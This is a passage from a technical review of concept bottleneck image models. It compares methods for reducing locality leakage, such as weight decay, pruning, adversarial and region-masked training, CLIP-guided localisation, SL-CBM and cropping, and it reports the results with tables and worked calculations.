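Weight decay has a better rationale because it shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, including unused ones that would otherwise keep their random starting values. Raman and colleagues tried several decay strengths on a seven-layer network. They could not get leakage below 0.6 without losing accuracy, and the strongest decay lowered it only to 0.5.

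A rough calculation suggests why the effect was small. The learning rate was 0.05 and the strongest weight decay was 0.04, so plain gradient descent multiplies an unused weight by 1 − 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.998 at each step. If the 256 training drawings come in batches of 32, then 50 passes take 400 steps, and the weight keeps 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 45%, of its starting value. With the weakest decay, 0.0004, it keeps about 99%. Some optimisers would shrink it faster, but a search with no limit on pixel values can change the prediction through even a very small weight.

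The team also tried residual connections, here meaning links from the image to the label that bypass the concepts. These can reduce concept leakage, because the concept scores no longer have to carry extra information about the label. Locality leakage stayed at 1 in seven-layer networks, which is unsurprising because the link gives the label predictor another input but doesn't restrict which pixels the concept predictor can use. In the August 2024 version of the paper, the team tested several other known methods for improving robustness and generalisation, and concluded that they don't solve the problem either.

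Pruning looked more promising at first, but it turned out to work only for small models with few concepts. In 2023, Raman and colleagues either removed the filters with the lowest weights from each layer or set the smallest weights in the whole network to zero. In both cases accuracy fell before leakage did. But when they pruned individual weights and then retrained for one pass through the data, the networks had high accuracy and low leakage, and the team called this a viable strategy. They found the limit on model size and number of concepts in the 2024 version, for which they pruned between 25% and 95% and retrained for five passes. Pruning selects weights by size, not by whether they bring in information from outside the region.

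### Adversarial training that targets the label

Raman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, fails to make concept-based models respect locality. On drawings with two shapes, leakage after adversarial training was between 0.6 and 0.9 at every network depth. It was at least 0.8 in networks with six or seven layers, and in shallow networks it was higher than without adversarial training.

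That conclusion is too general, because the training differed from the test in almost every respect:

| | Adversarial training | Search for locality leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that can change | The whole image | Only those outside the concept's region |
| Size of the change | Small | Unlimited |
| Method | One gradient step | Repeated gradient steps |
| What counts as damage | A change in the label | A change in a concept's probability |

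The last difference is probably the most important. If every drawing has the same label, as the paper's appendix describes, the label predictor can ignore the concepts and always give that label. A penalty for changing the label then has almost nothing to correct. In the main text of the 2024 version, the label instead records whether the drawing contains at least one square. Even with that label, the penalty misses many errors. If a drawing has two squares and altering the image makes the model mistake one for a triangle, the correct label is still "at least one square".

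The networks may therefore have had little training against the changes the search later used, so their high leakage is weak evidence about training that does target those changes.

### Training against changes outside the region

The training method of Heo and colleagues comes much closer, because it alters only the features that a person has marked as irrelevant. (Heo is also one of the authors of the locality paper.) The method minimises:

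error on x + α × the largest error on x + ε ⊙ m, where no entry of ε is larger than κ in size

Here m is again the mask of irrelevant features, and α sets how much the second term counts.

The team estimated the largest error in three ways: trying random noise, taking seven steps of projected gradient search, and computing interval bounds. They also tested an older method, the gradient penalty, which adds the squared gradient with respect to the irrelevant features to the training error. Because the penalty limits only the response to tiny changes, the team also combined it with the search and with the interval bounds.

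The experiments used ordinary classifiers rather than concept models, on images with a known distraction. In the first dataset, half of each image is a handwritten digit and the other half is a coloured decoy, which indicates the correct digit during training and a wrong one at test time. The second contains healthy and diseased leaves, and its test images have a plain background. The third is the set of skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside harmless blemishes. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, such as harmless blemishes without a patch, and its training time on the skin images relative to ordinary training.

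| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | not given |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| Gradient search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |
| Gradient search and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |

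Training against the worst change clearly helped on all three datasets. On a small set of everyday photographs, combining the search and the penalty also protected the model from noise in irrelevant areas. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.8% after this combined training, and from 96.4% to 87.5% after ordinary training.

The digits are the most relevant case for a concept's region because so much of each picture is irrelevant. Heo and colleagues use a linear model to show why having many irrelevant features makes training harder. Suppose one relevant feature gives the answer with a small random error of variance 1/K, and D irrelevant features each repeat the answer exactly. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 100, that weight is 0.5 when there are 100 irrelevant features but only about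 0.01 when there are 10,000. The model can still rely on the average of that many irrelevant features because the noise mostly cancels out.

Changes chosen by a gradient search don't cancel in this way, so training needs a good search. A weak search is especially harmful because there are many irrelevant features.

The permitted size of the change also affects accuracy. On the digits, gradient search gave an average accuracy of 19.1% with κ = 0.1 and 62.5% with κ = 1, compared with 15.1% from ordinary training. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from adversarial training that uses only small changes.

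Even the better methods left some dependence on the distraction. When Heo and colleagues painted over the coloured patches on harmless blemishes, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the model trained with gradient search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about 17 points, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. The drops still show that a model can score well on the original images while relying on a shortcut.

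Interval bounds take about half as long to compute as gradient search, judging by the running times in the paper's table, although the text mentions a tenfold difference. The bounds become too loose in deep networks. Annotation is usually the larger burden, since someone has to mark the irrelevant features in every training image. Heo and colleagues call this laborious and leave open how well the method works when the marking is incomplete.

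### Applying the method to concepts

A version for concept predictors could minimise:

error of g(x) on the concepts + α × (1/k) × Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|

Here x′ must match x inside the region of concept j and stay within κ of x elsewhere. The second term is locality leakage with a limit on how much the input can change. This term is zero for a predictor that gives every image the same probabilities, so the first term is needed to keep the predictions accurate.

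The difficulty is that each concept needs its own search. With CUB's 112 concepts, seven steps and two directions, every photograph would need 1,568 extra forward and backward passes through the network each time training used it. Choosing one concept and one direction at random for each photograph would reduce this to seven. Training would then cover all the concepts gradually, and the increase in computation would be closer to the fivefold increase that Heo and colleagues measured.

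In the drawings, the region always contains enough information to predict the concept, so a sound repair should keep concept accuracy at 100%. In CUB, the labels apply to a whole species and sometimes describe a tail that is hidden or has a different colour in the photograph. A model that stops inferring those labels from the head will match fewer of them, even though it has become more faithful to its concepts. Developers should therefore leave hidden parts out of the training and measure accuracy only on labels that match the photograph.

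Researchers should also test the result with a stronger search than the seven-step one used in training, because a network can reduce the penalty by making its gradients useless to that search.

### Labels that match what is visible

Better concept labels might remove some of the need for region masks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* examines this using pictures of three playing cards. Each of the 52 concepts is a particular card, and the class label is the poker hand. Every card labelled as present is visible. In one version the three cards are random, so no card helps to predict another.

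The models identified over 99.9% of the cards correctly. To see which pixels they used, Furby and colleagues computed saliency maps and measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card. For most concepts the share was 70–80%, compared with 30–40% for a network trained without concept labels. An even spread over the three cards would give 33%.

Accurate labels alone were not enough to make concept predictions depend on the right region. In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, which left only 11 concepts. The two and the four of hearts appeared only together, in the straight flush, so a model could use either card to predict both. Concept accuracy was again nearly perfect, but for most concepts the relevance no longer fell mainly on the right card.

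Results on chest X-rays were weaker. Models trained on labels for individual patients produced different saliency maps for different concepts, while models trained on only one combination of concepts per diagnosis highlighted much the same area for all of them. Even with individual labels, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas radiologists outlined. Some labels were also wrong, because software had extracted them from written reports and the team counted uncertain findings as present.

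These experiments support labelling each image separately and including many combinations of concepts, but they don't show that such labels produce low locality leakage. Networks trained on the drawings of squares and triangles had high leakage even though those drawings also have accurate labels and independent concepts. The models for the random cards might fail the same search, since their training pictures never show what else could appear beside a card. The relevance measure for the cards also ignores the background, so it would miss any dependence on the table between them.

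### Designs that tie concepts to places

Other researchers have changed the model itself so that each concept score comes with a location. Jeon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Locality-Aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, proposed one such design for label-free CBMs, which often miss concepts that occupy a small area, such as a beak. The group's fuller paper, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, explains the method in detail:

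1. An image network divides the picture into a grid and produces a list of features for each cell. The model averages these lists and computes every concept's logit from the average.
2. Separately, the vision-language model CLIP compares each cell's patch of the image with the text of each concept, such as "black beak".
3. Each concept has a prototype, a list of numbers meant to represent what it typically looks like. In each cell, training considers only the prototypes of the concepts that CLIP rates highest, and adjusts them so that together they help to predict the label.
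4. The model computes how much each cell contributes to each concept's logit. A penalty pushes this map of contributions towards the map of similarity between the cells and the concept's prototype.

The method needs no annotated regions because CLIP supplies the guidance. CLIP's accuracy on small patches therefore limits how accurate the method's locations can be, and vision-language models did badly on the generated birds with altered attributes.

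Jeon and colleagues tested the design on birds, other animals, cars and skin diseases. They report better localisation than earlier label-free models, with similar accuracy on the labels. Three of their four measures compare heat maps with annotated points or boxes. The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights a network's features by their gradients. The map of contributions in step 4 uses the same calculation, apart from a final step that removes negative values, so training directly improves nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures.

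Their fourth measure blanks out the box around a concept and records how far the score falls. This form of relevant masking is a more independent check because it changes the image and runs the model again, but it still doesn't test whether the score depends on anything outside the region. Take a predictor with the logit 3x₁ + 3x₃ − 3, where only x₁ is inside the region and both features start at 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.5, so the predictor does well on the deletion test, even though setting x₃ to 0 lowers it by the same amount.

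In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build the heat maps into the prediction. Their model starts from a pretrained image network, usually CLIP's, which they leave unchanged. A new layer uses the network's features to score every concept at each place in the image, which gives one map per concept. An attention module then combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the final concept scores. The heat map for a label is a weighted sum of the concept maps, with weights from the label predictor.

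Training rewards correct labels and concepts, and a further penalty encourages each place to support only a few concepts. Neither training nor the paper's definition of a faithful map uses outlines of the true regions. The definition requires only that the concept get the highest score when the map masks the image. A map for "white tail" that highlights the head would meet this definition if the head alone made "white tail" the top concept.

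RIVAL-10's outlines let Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compare their maps with the true regions. The table includes the better of the two earlier designs that they tested:

| Measure on RIVAL-10 | SL-CBM | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Overlap as a share of the combined area | 16.2% | 17.1% |
| Overlap as a share of the highlighted area | 44.6% | 39.3% |

The paper weights the overlap scores by label accuracy, which hardly changes them here because both models predict over 98% of the labels correctly. SL-CBM's maps are more compact, but more than half of the highlighted area still lies outside the attribute's outline. The maps for the earlier design came from Grad-CAM, so the comparison also reflects the difference in how the maps were made.

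On CUB, which has no outlines, the team masked each photograph with the model's own heat map and measured the effect on the label's probability. SL-CBM's average drop with the concept maps was 4.2%, compared with 6.8% and 7.9% for the earlier designs. A small drop means that the highlighted area contains most of what the model needs to predict the label, but the area may still be the wrong one for the concept. On RIVAL-10, for example, the design with the smallest drops, about 0.6%, produced maps that overlapped the true regions by only 5–6%.

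### Why a good heat map does not imply low leakage

None of the localisation measures in these papers is a worst-case search outside the region, and a model can have perfect heat maps but very high leakage. Suppose a concept's score comes entirely from one unit in the grid cell over the tail, so the heat map lies wholly on the tail. If that unit computes 3 − 6x₃, where x₃ is a pixel on the head (the bad predictor from the explanation of the search), then changing x₃ from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of "white tail" from 0.953 to 0.047, although no pixel of the tail has changed.

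Real networks have the connections that make this possible. Late units in a deep convolutional network have large receptive fields. In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information, so the features stored for the tail can include information about the head. Both SL-CBM and the design by Jeon's group compute their maps from these late features. SL-CBM also feeds a summary of the whole image into every concept score, so outside pixels can affect the score directly in a way the concept map doesn't show.

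Restricting each unit to a small patch blocks these routes, but the model must also select the right patch. The patch-based models of Saralajew and colleagues often selected the head when the concept described another part of the bird. A fix must control both where a score comes from and which pixels can influence the features at that location.

The missing test would be easy to add for SL-CBM. A tester could use RIVAL-10's outlines to hold each attribute's pixels constant, then search for the change to the other pixels, within valid values, that moves the attribute's score most. Running the same search on the earlier designs would show whether better maps also reduce leakage.

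### Cropping to the region

A more direct design gives the concept predictor only the region. In the August 2024 version of their paper, Raman and colleagues suggest restricting predictors to bounding boxes. For birds, one network could predict all the tail concepts from a crop of the tail, and another the beak concepts from a crop of the beak. If a person draws the boxes and the tester treats the whole crop as the region, locality leakage is 0.

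For large datasets, a second network has to draw the boxes, so the guarantee no longer holds for the whole system. If a change outside the tail moved the box to a black wing, the "white tail" score would fall, so the search for such changes has to include that network.

The combined system can still be easier to check. If an outside change doesn't move the box, the crop is identical and the score cannot change. Average leakage is at most the share of images in which an outside change can move the box, so if that share is 5%, average leakage is at most 0.05. Even small shifts count as movement, so rounding the box's edges to a coarse grid, such as every 16 pixels, helps.

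Cropping also removes legitimate context, such as the lighting in the rest of the scene or the head used to judge a beak's length. It doesn't correct bad labels either, so a tail predictor trained on species-wide labels may still predict a tail's colour from its length. If the locator finds no visible tail, the model should report that the concept cannot be judged instead of scoring whatever the box contains.

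The crop has a practical advantage over a heat map because it is the predictor's entire input. A user who sees "white tail: 0.05" beside a picture of a wing can tell at once that the locator has failed.
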